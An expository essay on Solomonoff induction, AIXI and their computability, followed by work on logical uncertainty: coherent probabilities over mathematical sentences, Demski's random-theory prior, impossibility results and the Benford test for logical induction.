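# Logical uncertainty and reflective Solomonoff induction

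## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and what they assume

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical definition of an ideal predictor. Given a string of past observations, it considers every computer program that could have produced the string, gives more weight to the shorter programs, and averages their predictions of what comes next. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to AIXI, an ideal agent that uses the same kind of prediction to choose actions that earn reward. No computer can run either one exactly. Researchers use them as standards that describe what learning would look like with unlimited computing power.

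Solomonoff induction makes two assumptions about the predictor. The first, called logical omniscience, is that the predictor knows everything its hypotheses imply, however long the calculation. A reasoner without logical omniscience faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things it already knows. For example, it may know the definition of pi but not the value of a very late digit. The second assumption is that the predictor is outside the world it predicts, because it is too powerful to appear in any of its own hypotheses. Dropping this assumption requires a reflective version of Solomonoff induction, which can model a world that contains the predictor.

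### The universal mixture

Bits arrive one at a time, and before each bit the predictor states a probability that it will be a 1. The bits come from some environment μ, a rule that fixes the probability μ(x) that the sequence starts with the string x. The predictor does not know μ. A Bayesian handles this by taking a class of candidate environments ν, giving each a weight, and adding them up:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

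The probability of a 1 after x is the ratio ξ(x1)/ξ(x). Candidates that gave x a low probability lose their influence on this ratio.

Solomonoff let the class contain everything a computer can compute and gave each ν the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where K(ν), the description length, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. An environment that takes 20 bits to specify gets a weight of about one in a million, and each further bit halves the weight. The weighted sum is called the universal mixture. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present the choice as reconciling Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the facts with Ockham's preference for the simplest.

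There is a second definition, which agrees with the first up to a constant factor. Feed a universal computer U with coin flips in place of a program, and ask how likely its output is to begin with x:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum is over programs p whose output starts with x, excluding copies with unnecessary bits added at the end, and ℓ(p) is the length of p. Every program is deterministic, so the only uncertainty is about which one is running.

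Some programs print x and then hang. They count towards M(x) but towards neither M(x0) nor M(x1), so those two can add up to less than M(x). A probability assignment that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. No general procedure can identify all the programs that hang, so we can't just exclude them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives two readings of the lost probability. It is either a real chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent means death, or a defect of the predictor, which leaves open how to share out the missing probability. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is wary of the first reading, since a modeller who thinks the world might end could encode that event in the bits. On his account the semimeasure is mainly a technical device. One can also rescale M at each step so that the probabilities of the two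 possible next bits add up to one, but the result is less computable than M, as discussed below.

The property that makes the mixture useful is dominance. Since each μ in the class is one term of the sum, the total can never fall below that term:

$$M(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)\quad\text{for every string }x$$

again up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg argues that this inequality does all the work in the theory's guarantees. Other computable weights would serve too, provided that every hypothesis gets some, and he doubts that the preference for short programs adds anything to the explanation of why the method predicts well.

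### How fast it learns

Dominance leads to an error bound in a few steps, which Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, lays out. He works with the rescaled M; rescaling only raises its values, so dominance survives. Divide the inequality through and take logarithms, and ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most K(μ) ln 2 for every string. The logarithm for a whole string is the sum of the logarithms for its single bits. So if one averages over the sequences that μ produces, the relative entropy between the two predictors (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are), summed over all steps, also stays under K(μ) ln 2. For a single bit, the squared difference between two probabilities is at most half their relative entropy. Therefore

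$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

up to an additive constant, where $x_{<t}$ is everything before step t. Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind in 1978. Some texts give it as K ln 2, because they add up the error on both symbols.

For an environment of 100 bits, ignoring the constant, the total expected squared error over the infinite future is at most 0.3466 × 100, or about 34.7. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of steps with an error of 0.1 or more is under 3,470. For errors of 0.5 or more, it is under 139.

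A cruder argument works if the environment is deterministic. M gives the true sequence a probability of at least $2^{-100}$, however long the sequence runs. Each time M gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, M(x) drops by at least half, so this can happen at most 100 times.

The bound does not specify when the errors occur, and it can be very loose. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a sequence that repeats one complex image of about a million bits. The total bound allows about a million errors. A sharper bound uses the description length of the environment given what the predictor has already seen. After the predictor has seen the image once, this bound allows only a handful of further errors.

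There are two larger caveats. First, a length such as "100 bits" is defined only relative to a choice of universal computer. Changing the computer shifts all description lengths by at most a constant, but for any one sequence that constant can outweigh everything else. Second, μ must be computable. This is a much weaker assumption than those of ordinary statistics, but it is still an assumption about nature, and Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate.

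### AIXI's action rule

AIXI lives in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The simplest version has a fixed lifetime of m cycles, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule in one line:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

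The formula is easiest to read from the right. For a given complete history of actions, observations and rewards up to cycle m, the last sum adds up the weights of every program q that would answer those actions with exactly those observations and rewards. This is the universal mixture extended to environments that respond to what the agent does. Programs that conflict with anything in the agent's actual past drop out, and this is the only part of the rule that corresponds to learning.

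The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the end. The alternating sums and maxima in front of it represent planning, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and the opponent's. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum selects the best action given what the agent has seen so far. The arg max at the front selects the first action of the best plan. The agent takes that action, receives a new observation, and repeats the calculation.

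The predictor's guarantee does not fully apply to AIXI. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it took, so it can keep a false belief about an action it never tries. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that AIXI therefore explores too little to become optimal in the long run in every environment.

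*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains AIXI through a character called Alexei, who plays a video game from outside the screen. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but he always knows how any given game would respond to a given sequence of button presses. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

### Levels of computability

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, but finer distinctions describe it more precisely. A number is **computable** if some program can calculate it to any requested accuracy and then stop. It is **lower semicomputable** if a program can produce estimates that converge to it and never decrease. It is **limit computable** if a program can produce estimates that converge to it, even if they rise and fall along the way. In the last two cases, an observer cannot tell how close the current estimate is.

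M(x) is lower semicomputable because we can approximate it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to a running total when it finishes printing x. The prediction for the next bit is harder to approximate because it is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of both parts rise, but at different speeds, so the estimated ratio can go up or down. Leike and Hutter worked out how computable each variant is, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) does the same for AIXI.

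| Object | Where it falls |
|---|---|
| M(x), the probability of a string | lower semicomputable, not computable |
| M's prediction of the next bit | limit computable, not lower semicomputable |
| M rescaled to lose no probability | limit computable, not lower semicomputable |
| M without the programs that hang | not limit computable, for some universal computers |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, as first defined | not limit computable, for some universal computers |
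| AIXI content with nearly the best action, value defined recursively | limit computable |

Hutter's 2012 survey described AIXI's actions as limit computable, which the later work corrects. When two actions have exactly the same value, their running estimates can swap order forever, so the choice never settles. An agent that accepts any action within some small ε of the best avoids this. The original infinite-horizon definition also conditions on the agent surviving forever, which is hard to compute with a semimeasure. Defining value step by step removes this problem. For the fixed-lifetime rule above, the proved upper bound on the exact version is one level above limit computable, and the proved lower bound does not rule out a lower level.

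Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to be useful, because an ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything less computable. Sterkenburg replies that limit computability is less useful than it seems. Anyone who uses such a predictor has to decide at each step when to stop refining the estimate and commit to a number. If a program can make that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and loses the guarantee. If no program can, a computer cannot carry out the method.

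### Putnam's diagonal argument

The argument that a computable predictor must lose the guarantee goes back to Hilary Putnam's 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's project of a formal inductive logic. Putnam required a method to be computable and to eventually pick up every computable pattern, and showed that no method can meet both requirements.

For any computable predictor, there is an environment that runs the predictor on the bits so far and outputs whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability, or a 1 if the probabilities are equal. This environment is computable because the predictor is. At every step, the predictor gives the bit that comes next a probability of at most one half.

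For example, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of ones so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). The first estimate is 1/2, a tie, so the environment outputs 1. The estimate rises to 2/3, and the environment outputs 0. It returns to 1/2, and the environment outputs 1. It then rises to 3/5, and the environment outputs 0. The simple alternating sequence 101010… therefore defeats Laplace's rule. A more sophisticated predictor would learn this pattern, but a different sequence, built from that predictor's own code, would defeat it.

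Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence of description length up to n must be roughly n bits long or longer. A hostile environment can run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction, and its description is at most a constant number of bits longer than the predictor's. A predictor much shorter than n bits would therefore fail on some sequence of description length up to n. So no short computable rule can learn all moderately complex sequences, even with unlimited time and data.

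If M's predictions were computable, we could apply the same construction to M, and the resulting hostile sequence would have a finite description length, say 100 bits. Dominance would then keep M's probability for the sequence above $2^{-100}$ forever. But the construction halves that probability at every step, so it would be below $2^{-100}$ by step 101. This contradiction shows that M is not computable.

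M's predictions are not even lower semicomputable, as Sterkenburg shows in a short proof. If they were, one could use rising estimates of them to search for a run of 1s long enough that the estimate for another 1 passes one half. Such a run must exist, since M learns the all-ones sequence. One could then write down that run followed by a 0, and repeat the search from there without end. This would produce a computable sequence on which M goes wrong infinitely often, when it should go wrong only finitely often.

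Solomonoff's predictor M, as a semimeasure, belongs to its own hypothesis class, because a universal computer fed with random coin flips produces bits distributed according to M. But no hypothesis in the class can calculate M's prediction and act on it. No program in the mixture therefore describes a world in which some object displays M's current probability for the next bit, or in which a rival plays against M knowing what M will predict. jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, states that the method suits agents in computable environments, and that an environment containing the predictor is not computable.

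More computing power alone does not close the gap between the predictor and its hypothesis class. If every hypothesis can use a device that solves the halting problem, the predictor for that larger class needs a still stronger device, and the same two diagonal arguments apply at each level of the hierarchy. The main alternative is to use reflective oracles, which avoid this problem by answering at random in just the cases where a fixed answer would contradict itself.

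### The pi-digit screen

The other assumption, logical omniscience, matters even in worlds that are entirely computable. Suppose a screen in the agent's world shows a 1 at step t if digit number $10^{20+t}$ of pi is a 7, and a 0 otherwise. A few lines of code specify this rule completely, so its description length is small. The code would take extremely long to run, but description length does not depend on running time.

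An observer of the screen can be unsure about two different things. The first is what drives the screen, which might be a program that shows digits of pi or a random device that shows a 1 a tenth of the time. This is ordinary uncertainty, and watching the screen reduces it. Suppose the pi program is 100 bits longer than the random device's description, and about a tenth of the chosen digits are 7s. Each step adds an average of 0.47 bits to the random hypothesis's log loss and nothing to the pi hypothesis's. After about 213 steps, this difference offsets the pi program's extra length, and soon afterwards the pi hypothesis has nearly all the weight.

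The other question is which digit the screen will show next, given that it shows digits of pi. Only calculation can settle this, however long someone watches the screen, because the next digit is already determined, unlike the result of a coin toss. A person with a laptop who is certain of the rule but hasn't calculated the next digit would still reasonably give each possibility a 10 per cent probability.

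Solomonoff's predictor never assigns a probability of 10 per cent for that reason. In Rathmanner and Hutter's account of the sum over programs, the probability of a string given a program is 1 if the program prints it and 0 if it does not, with no allowance for output that has not been worked out. Once the weight has moved to the program that prints pi, the predictor is close to certain of the correct value of each new bit. Rathmanner and Hutter give every 74th digit of pi as an example of a structure that the predictor, M, would eventually recognise.

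This follows from probability theory and would hold for any weights on any programs. If A implies B, then the probability of B given A is 1, even if checking the implication would take longer than the age of the universe. A deterministic program implies its output. As Hutter stresses, AIXI's architecture contains no deductive machinery, and logical reasoning would have to emerge because it helps to collect reward. But the condition under the last sum in AIXI's rule, that q outputs these percepts given these actions, already presupposes the result of every such deduction.

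The statistician Leonard Savage noted that a person asked to bet money on a remote digit of pi must, to comply with the theory of personal probability, calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Hacking answered in 1967 that the same problem arises whenever a belief has consequences that the believer has not drawn. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz cautions that "credence" is a theoretical term, so it takes further argument to infer people's credences from speech and behaviour, such as their saying "I don't know the 12th digit of pi". His warning is fair as a point about human psychology, but it is less helpful to someone designing a predictor that must assign a probability to the next bit of the screen before the calculation finishes.

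Simply assigning a sensible probability is not enough either. The entry on logical uncertainty at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on AI alignment, shows why with a puzzle. Suppose the probability that the googolth digit of pi is odd is one half. One of the two parities is false, and in classical logic a false mathematical statement implies everything, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. So a bet on the digit appears to be worth at least 500 million dollars. The mistake is to use classical logic to work out what would happen in the impossible case. A reasoner who gives that case a probability of one half needs an account of it in which not everything follows, and ordinary probability theory does not supply one.

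## Coherent probabilities for mathematical sentences

The most direct way to represent logical uncertainty is to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. The sentences belong to a fixed formal language, and a theory T supplies the axioms. T is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers with addition and multiplication. PA can describe any computer program, so "digit number $10^{20}$ of pi is a 7" can be written as one of its sentences. PA can also prove the correct answer to any question of this kind, since a complete record of the calculation counts as a proof.

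### The axioms and Gaifman's theorem

A probability assignment P gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call P coherent with respect to T if it meets two conditions:

1. If φ is a theorem of T, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Other familiar rules follow. "φ or not-φ" is a theorem, and φ and not-φ exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(not-φ) = 1. If φ implies ψ, then φ excludes not-ψ, so P(φ) + P(not-ψ) is at most 1, and P(φ) is at most P(ψ). Provably equivalent sentences therefore have the same probability. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, starts from a different list of axioms, the main one being P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ), and reaches the same assignments.

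The standard result about such assignments is Gaifman's theorem, which goes back to *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (Gaifman, 1964). A model of T is a structure in which all the axioms hold and every other sentence is either true or false. P is coherent exactly when there is a probability distribution over the models of T such that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the probability that φ is true in a randomly chosen model.

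A distribution over models gives a coherent P. For the other direction, we list all the sentences and decide them one at a time. We accept the first with its probability under P, and otherwise accept its negation. We then decide the second in the same way, using its conditional probability given the first decision, and so on. By additivity, each φ is accepted with probability P(φ). A contradictory combination has probability 0, and any proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many sentences, so the infinite list of accepted sentences is consistent. It is also complete, since it contains either φ or its negation for every φ. Every consistent theory has a model, so this procedure gives a distribution over models. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* also proves that the axioms are sufficient by constructing theories.

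A coherent P can be uncertain only about sentences that T leaves open. If PA is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute the sentence "PA is consistent", which is true in some models of PA and false in others, so a coherent P could give it a probability of 0.8. Yuan describes this as uncertainty about which model is the "true" natural numbers. But the digits of pi are the same in every model, so P must give each claim about them a probability of 0 or 1. A coherent assignment is logically omniscient, like Solomonoff's predictor. Garrabrant and colleagues treat it as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach by thinking forever, and look for programs that approach that state.

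### Demski's random theories

One might try to reuse Solomonoff's universal mixture M by numbering the sentences and letting bit n record whether sentence n is true. Abram Demski explains why this fails in a 2012 paper, *Logical Prior Probability*. M takes no account of what the bits stand for, so after learning that A is true it would still leave some probability for not-A. Demski builds the logic into the random process instead:

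1. Start with the axioms of T. (Demski's own version starts with none.)
2. Draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely.
3. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat forever.

P(φ) is the probability that the process keeps φ at some point.

As a toy example, suppose the only sentences are A, B and their negations, and T rules out A and B both being true. Each draw produces A with probability 0.3, B with 0.3, not-A with 0.2 and not-B with 0.2. If A comes first, the process keeps it. If not-B comes first, A must still be drawn before not-A, which happens with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If B or not-A comes first, the process can never add A. So P(A) = 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42. By symmetry, P(B) is also 0.42, and the remaining 0.16 is the probability of the theory in which both are false.

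The same process works with infinitely many sentences. A theorem of T never contradicts the sentences already kept, so the process eventually draws and keeps it. For any φ, the process eventually keeps either φ or its negation, and never both. The result is a random complete consistent theory, so P is coherent by Gaifman's theorem. P also has a counterpart of dominance, because any sentence that T does not refute could be drawn first, so its probability is at least the chance of drawing it.

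No computer can carry out step 3 exactly, because no general procedure detects every consistent set of sentences. Demski approximates it with a program that runs repeated trials. In trial t, the program spends time t looking for a contradiction after each draw and drops the latest sentence if it finds one. The trial ends when the program has kept either φ or not-φ. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so undetected contradictions become rarer as t grows, and the proportion of trials that end with φ converges to P(φ). Demski's prior is therefore limit computable.

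According to Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (2013), Paul Christiano noticed a side effect of the preference for short sentences. If we condition on exactly 90 per cent of $10^{100}$ unrelated claims φ(1), φ(2), … being true, a reasonable probability for any one of them is 0.9. But Demski's process in effect flips a fair coin for each claim it meets until it has made $10^{99}$ of them false. This takes about $2 \times 10^{99}$ claims, and all the rest must then be true. The process tends to meet claims with short descriptions first, so φ(1) gets a probability of about 0.5, as does φ(c) for an enormous number c that has a short formula. The prior therefore treats easily described cases as more likely than others to be exceptions to a statistical rule, even when nothing links them to the exceptions.

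### Learning general laws

Demski's prior also fails to learn some general laws from their instances. For each number n, PA proves that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction from PA's axioms. Together, these instances amount to the consistency of PA. But "PA is inconsistent" might be the first sentence drawn, so it keeps a positive probability however many instances one checks. Demski acknowledges that a generalisation's probability need not approach 1 as confirmed instances accumulate.

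Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) require this kind of learning in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*. They use higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions as well as individual objects. Their main addition to coherence is the Gaifman condition, which sets the probability of "φ(n) for every n" equal to the limit of the probabilities of the finite conjunctions "φ(0) and … and φ(n)". They combine it with the principle that a possible sentence should have a probability above zero, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. They name this principle after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot.

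The two requirements conflict if "possible" means "true in some model". For example, every instance of "PA is consistent" is a theorem and has probability 1, so the Gaifman condition gives the sentence probability 1 and its negation probability 0, even though the negation is true in some models. Hutter and colleagues therefore weaken Cournot's principle to cover only sentences true in a restricted kind of model. In arithmetic, the restriction excludes models with extra "numbers" that no numeral names. Choosing an allowed model for each sentence that has one, and giving the chosen models positive weights that sum to 1, then satisfies both requirements.

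Hutter and colleagues assign probabilities to whole models, whereas Demski builds a theory sentence by sentence. The model-based approach learns general laws, but it is much further from anything a computer can do. In *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, a mailing-list discussion of this work, Demski replied to Laurent (2013) that the Gaifman condition was probably a bad idea and that no limit-computable assignment fully satisfies it.

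### Why no coherent assignment is computable

Even without the Gaifman condition, coherence is out of reach for a computable assignment. Suppose a program could calculate P(φ) to any requested accuracy, with P coherent and each axiom of PA given probability 1. One could then use P to construct a complete theory:

1. List all the sentences, and go through them in order.
2. Let C be the conjunction of everything kept so far, with P(C) above zero. For the next sentence φ, coherence gives P(C and φ) + P(C and not-φ) = P(C), so at least one of the two terms is above zero.
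3. Calculate both terms more and more accurately until one of them is certainly above zero. Keep φ or not-φ accordingly.

The program only waits for evidence that one of two numbers is positive, which must eventually arrive. It never has to establish that a number is exactly zero, which might take forever. The resulting theory is complete because it settles every sentence, and consistent because a contradictory conjunction would have probability 0. It contains the axioms of PA because their negations have probability 0, and it is computable because a program can list the theory's decisions in order.

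No such theory exists, however. If one did, we could write a program e that checks whether the theory contains the sentence "e outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the theory contains it and 1 if not. Either way e halts, so PA proves what e outputs. The theory contains PA, so it must contain both the true statement about e's output and the opposite claim, which contradicts its consistency. The argument resembles Putnam's construction of a sequence that defeats a given predictor, with a theory in the predictor's place.

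Computing P would not necessarily reveal which sentences are theorems, because P may give probability 1 to sentences that are not theorems, and no finite calculation can establish that a number is exactly 1. A quicker argument against computability, which assumes that P would reveal the theorems, therefore fails. P cannot be approximated from below either, because rising estimates of P(φ) and P(not-φ) would bound P(φ) from both sides and make P computable. Limit computability, which Demski's prior achieves, is therefore the best available of the levels set out earlier.

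### Sentences with two quantifiers

A limit-computable assignment might still learn the simplest general laws, the Π₁ sentences. These have the form "for every n, φ(n)", where a program can check each case. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every m there is an n such that φ(m, n)". The statement that there are infinitely many twin primes is Π₂, because it means that for every m there is a pair of twin primes beyond m.

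Will Sawin and Demski proved that if an agent's probability for each true Π₁ sentence converges to 1, then, given some plausible coherence properties, some short true Π₂ sentences get arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit. They obtained the result in July 2013 at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the write-up.

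A self-referential argument shows how this can happen. Suppose a program produces estimates that converge to P, and P gives every true Π₁ sentence probability 1. Take a sentence ψ equivalent to "for every k, there is a stage later than k at which the estimate for ψ is below 1/k". Suppose ψ is false. Then for some k the estimates stay at 1/k or higher at every stage after k, so P(ψ) is at least 1/k. But the claim that they stay there is a true Π₁ sentence, so it has probability 1. It also implies not-ψ, so P(ψ) must be 0, a contradiction. Therefore ψ is true, and for every k its estimates fall below 1/k at some stage after k. Since the estimates converge to P(ψ), P(ψ) is 0.

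The argument uses only two consequences of coherence, the rules for negations and implications. Even this trade is impossible for a fully coherent assignment. If a limit-computable coherent assignment gave every true Π₁ sentence probability 1, we could use a device that solves the halting problem to construct from it a complete consistent theory containing all those sentences, as in the previous proof. The program e, given the same device, would then refute that theory, since the true Π₁ sentences are enough to verify the device's answers. So a limit-computable coherent assignment must give some true Π₁ sentences probability less than 1, as Demski's prior does.

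### Putnam's two conditions

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) arrive at similar limits from the philosophy of science in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. Putnam wanted the language of an inductive logic to be rich enough for scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities to be in some sense accessible. Mercier and colleagues take the first condition to require at least the language of arithmetic, and treat computability as the ideal for the second. They then test how far one has to weaken the axioms.

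Mercier and colleagues begin with the system of Gaifman and Snir (1982), which adds empirical predicates, such as "the n-th swan is white", to the language of arithmetic. In this system every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1, and only empirical matters are uncertain. No formula of arithmetic can define such a probability assignment. If one could, "P(φ) = 1" would define truth in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The assignment is therefore far above the limit-computable level. Gaifman and Snir knew of the problem and proposed requiring definability only for simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain hardly any arithmetic, so the proposal gives up the rich language it was supposed to support.

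Replacing truth with provability does not help if the Gaifman condition is kept. PA proves every true claim that some number passes a checkable test, so those claims get probability 1. If no number passes the test, each instance has probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition so does the claim that some number passes it. The same reasoning extends to sentences with more quantifiers, one layer of quantifiers at a time. P therefore equals truth on purely arithmetical sentences, and Tarski's theorem applies again.

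Dropping the Gaifman condition as well leaves the two coherence axioms. Mercier and colleagues construct limit-computable assignments that satisfy them by building several complete theories from different empirical assumptions and taking a weighted average. They also prove, by the route described above, that one can't improve on limit computability. They consider the limit-computable construction close to useless in practice. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they often know how fast their estimates converge, whereas limit computability provides no convergence rate. Their assessment seems right for anyone who needs a probability now, but coherence can still describe the probabilities a good reasoner should eventually reach.

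### Relaxing omniscience

These impossibility results depend on giving every theorem probability 1, a requirement philosophers had proposed relaxing long before. The main argument for the requirement is that a bookmaker can sell an incoherent bettor a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money. Hacking replied in 1967, roughly, that the bookmaker must know the relevant logical facts to do this. If neither party has proved that φ implies ψ, neither can recognise the guaranteed loss. On this view, a person's probabilities need to respect only the logical facts that the person knows. The drawback is that the rules give no guidance about logical facts the person doesn't know, so someone who has not yet found the proof may give φ a probability of 0.9 and ψ a probability of 0.1.

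In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber treats logical facts as things one can learn, in order to solve a puzzle about old evidence. Evidence that a scientist already knows has probability 1, so conditioning on it cannot raise the probability of a new theory. Yet scientists are often encouraged when a theory explains an old observation. According to *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, Garber's answer is that they learn that the theory implies the observation, and condition on that.

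David Corfield gives an example in the comments on Yuan's post. Someone is 50 per cent sure of a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. They then find that it gives the right area for a flat ring, which is a special case. A correct formula would certainly pass this test. If the probability that the formula is wrong but still passes is 0.1, the new probability that it is right is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent.

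The calculation is sound, but it assumes the value 0.1 without justifying it. Garber treats "H implies E" as a new basic sentence whose meaning the probability axioms only partly capture. This lets an agent be uncertain whether H implies E, but it leaves out most of the mathematics that would make one probability more reasonable than another.

Another proposal is to spread probability over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contain hidden contradictions. With no restriction on these worlds, believing A and "A implies B" would not constrain the probability of B. Mercier and colleagues suggest restoring only this inference, by requiring that B have probability 1 given A and "A implies B". But if all the axioms of logic and arithmetic have probability 1, applying this rule at each step of a proof gives every theorem probability 1 again. To remain uncertain about theorems, a reasoner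 has to be unsure of some axioms or apply the rule only some of the time.

Hahn's note limits the set of sentences instead. Its imaginary mathematician has a finite memory, holds beliefs about a finite set of sentences, and must be coherent only about proofs that fit inside the set. Demski attributes a similar proposal to Gaifman. This makes the problem finite, but the probabilities depend on which sentences are in the set. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) instead uses probabilities that obey certain logical constraints but may differ between equivalent sentences.

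### Before the proof arrives

All these proposals allow a reasoner to be unsure of a theorem, but none determines how unsure it should be. Programs that converge to a coherent assignment have the same weakness. For example, a program could give a probability of 99 per cent to "this digit is a 7" for every digit of pi until it calculates that digit, then switch to 0 or 1. Its limit can be coherent, but at any moment it is badly wrong about most of the digits it has not yet calculated. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a method that gives reasonable probabilities only after running the calculation defeats the purpose of having them.

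Demski hoped that his approximation would behave better than this. It treats a sentence whose proof is out of reach like one that has no proof, and bases its probability on how well the sentence fits the available evidence. He expected the probability of a general law to rise as its instances turned out true, but he did not make this precise. *An Untrollable Mathematician* proves a more limited property for a related process. While a sentence is undecided, its probability stays between fixed bounds, because the process might draw the sentence or its negation next. An adversary who chooses the order in which theorems are proved therefore cannot push the probability arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, although the bounds can be very wide.

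Garrabrant and colleagues propose a stronger condition called inductive coherence. Suppose a program lists an endless series of theorems, reaching the n-th in time polynomial in n, and their proofs grow too long to find in time. The estimate made at stage n for the n-th theorem must then converge to 1. Similarly, if the program lists groups of three sentences and exactly one in each group is provably true, the sum of the three estimates must converge to 1. In both cases, the reasoner must recognize the pattern without waiting for the individual proofs.

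According to Scott Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he defined this goal in July 2015, and a few months later Benya Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's prior achieves it. The modified process draws random programs that print sentences, and keeps a program's whole output if it finds no contradiction with what it has already kept. The fast program in the example has a fixed length, so it is almost certain to be drawn at late stages. Its sentences are all theorems, so they never contradict the axioms, and the process accepts them long before it could prove them.

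This works for patterns in what is provable, but the late digits of pi follow no known pattern of that kind. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that an inductively coherent program need not assign 10 per cent probability to the claim that the $10^{100}$th digit of pi is a 7.

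## Learning the frequency of truths that cannot be checked in time

Assigning sensible probabilities to late digits of pi requires something closer to statistics. Garrabrant began working on this problem in 2014. According to his *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he told Demski in December 2013 about his proposal for a distribution over complete theories, and the two worked on it until they found that it behaved badly. In August 2014 they visited MIRI, where they discussed, among other things, the probability of a claim about a very late digit. Soon afterwards Garrabrant set a new problem for the study group that he and Demski ran in Los Angeles. The group failed to solve it for about six months, until Garrabrant found a solution in March 2015 that he calls "really hacky and ugly".

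### Harder questions as time grows

Demski's prior is designed so that the probability of each single sentence converges to a good limit. This goal is too easy for digits of pi, since a search through all proofs eventually settles each one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes Garrabrant's remedy, which is to ask harder questions as the program gets more time. In his example, the program has $2^n$ steps at stage n to give a probability that digit number n↑↑↑↑n of pi is a 5. The arrows stand for an operation that grows so fast that the program never has time to compute the digit. The question is then whether its answers converge to 1/10.

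Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, motivate the change with a simple case. If someone wants a quick estimate of whether a mathematical sentence is true, and 25 per cent of similar sentences have turned out true, a probability near 0.25 seems right. A requirement on the limit of each sentence's probability does not account for this reasoning. They therefore consider a single program that gives each sentence one probability within a time bound, and take the limit of these probabilities along a sequence of sentences.

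### The Benford test

The test uses the numbers 3↑ⁿ3, which these rules define:

$$3\uparrow^1 k=3^k,\qquad 3\uparrow^n 1=3,\qquad 3\uparrow^n k=3\uparrow^{n-1}\big(3\uparrow^n(k-1)\big)$$

For n = 1 the result is 27, and for n = 2 it is $3^{27}$, or 7,625,597,484,987. For n = 3 it is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and we will probably never know its first digit.

All these numbers are powers of 3. A power $3^k$ starts with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of $k\log_{10}3$ is below $\log_{10}2$. These fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as k grows, so the share of powers of 3 that start with a 1 tends to $\log_{10}2$, about 0.301. This is an instance of Benford's law, by which the first digit is d with frequency $\log_{10}(1+1/d)$ in many collections of numbers. Someone who knows only that 3↑³3 is a power of 3 has no better estimate than 0.301 for the probability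 that it starts with a 1.

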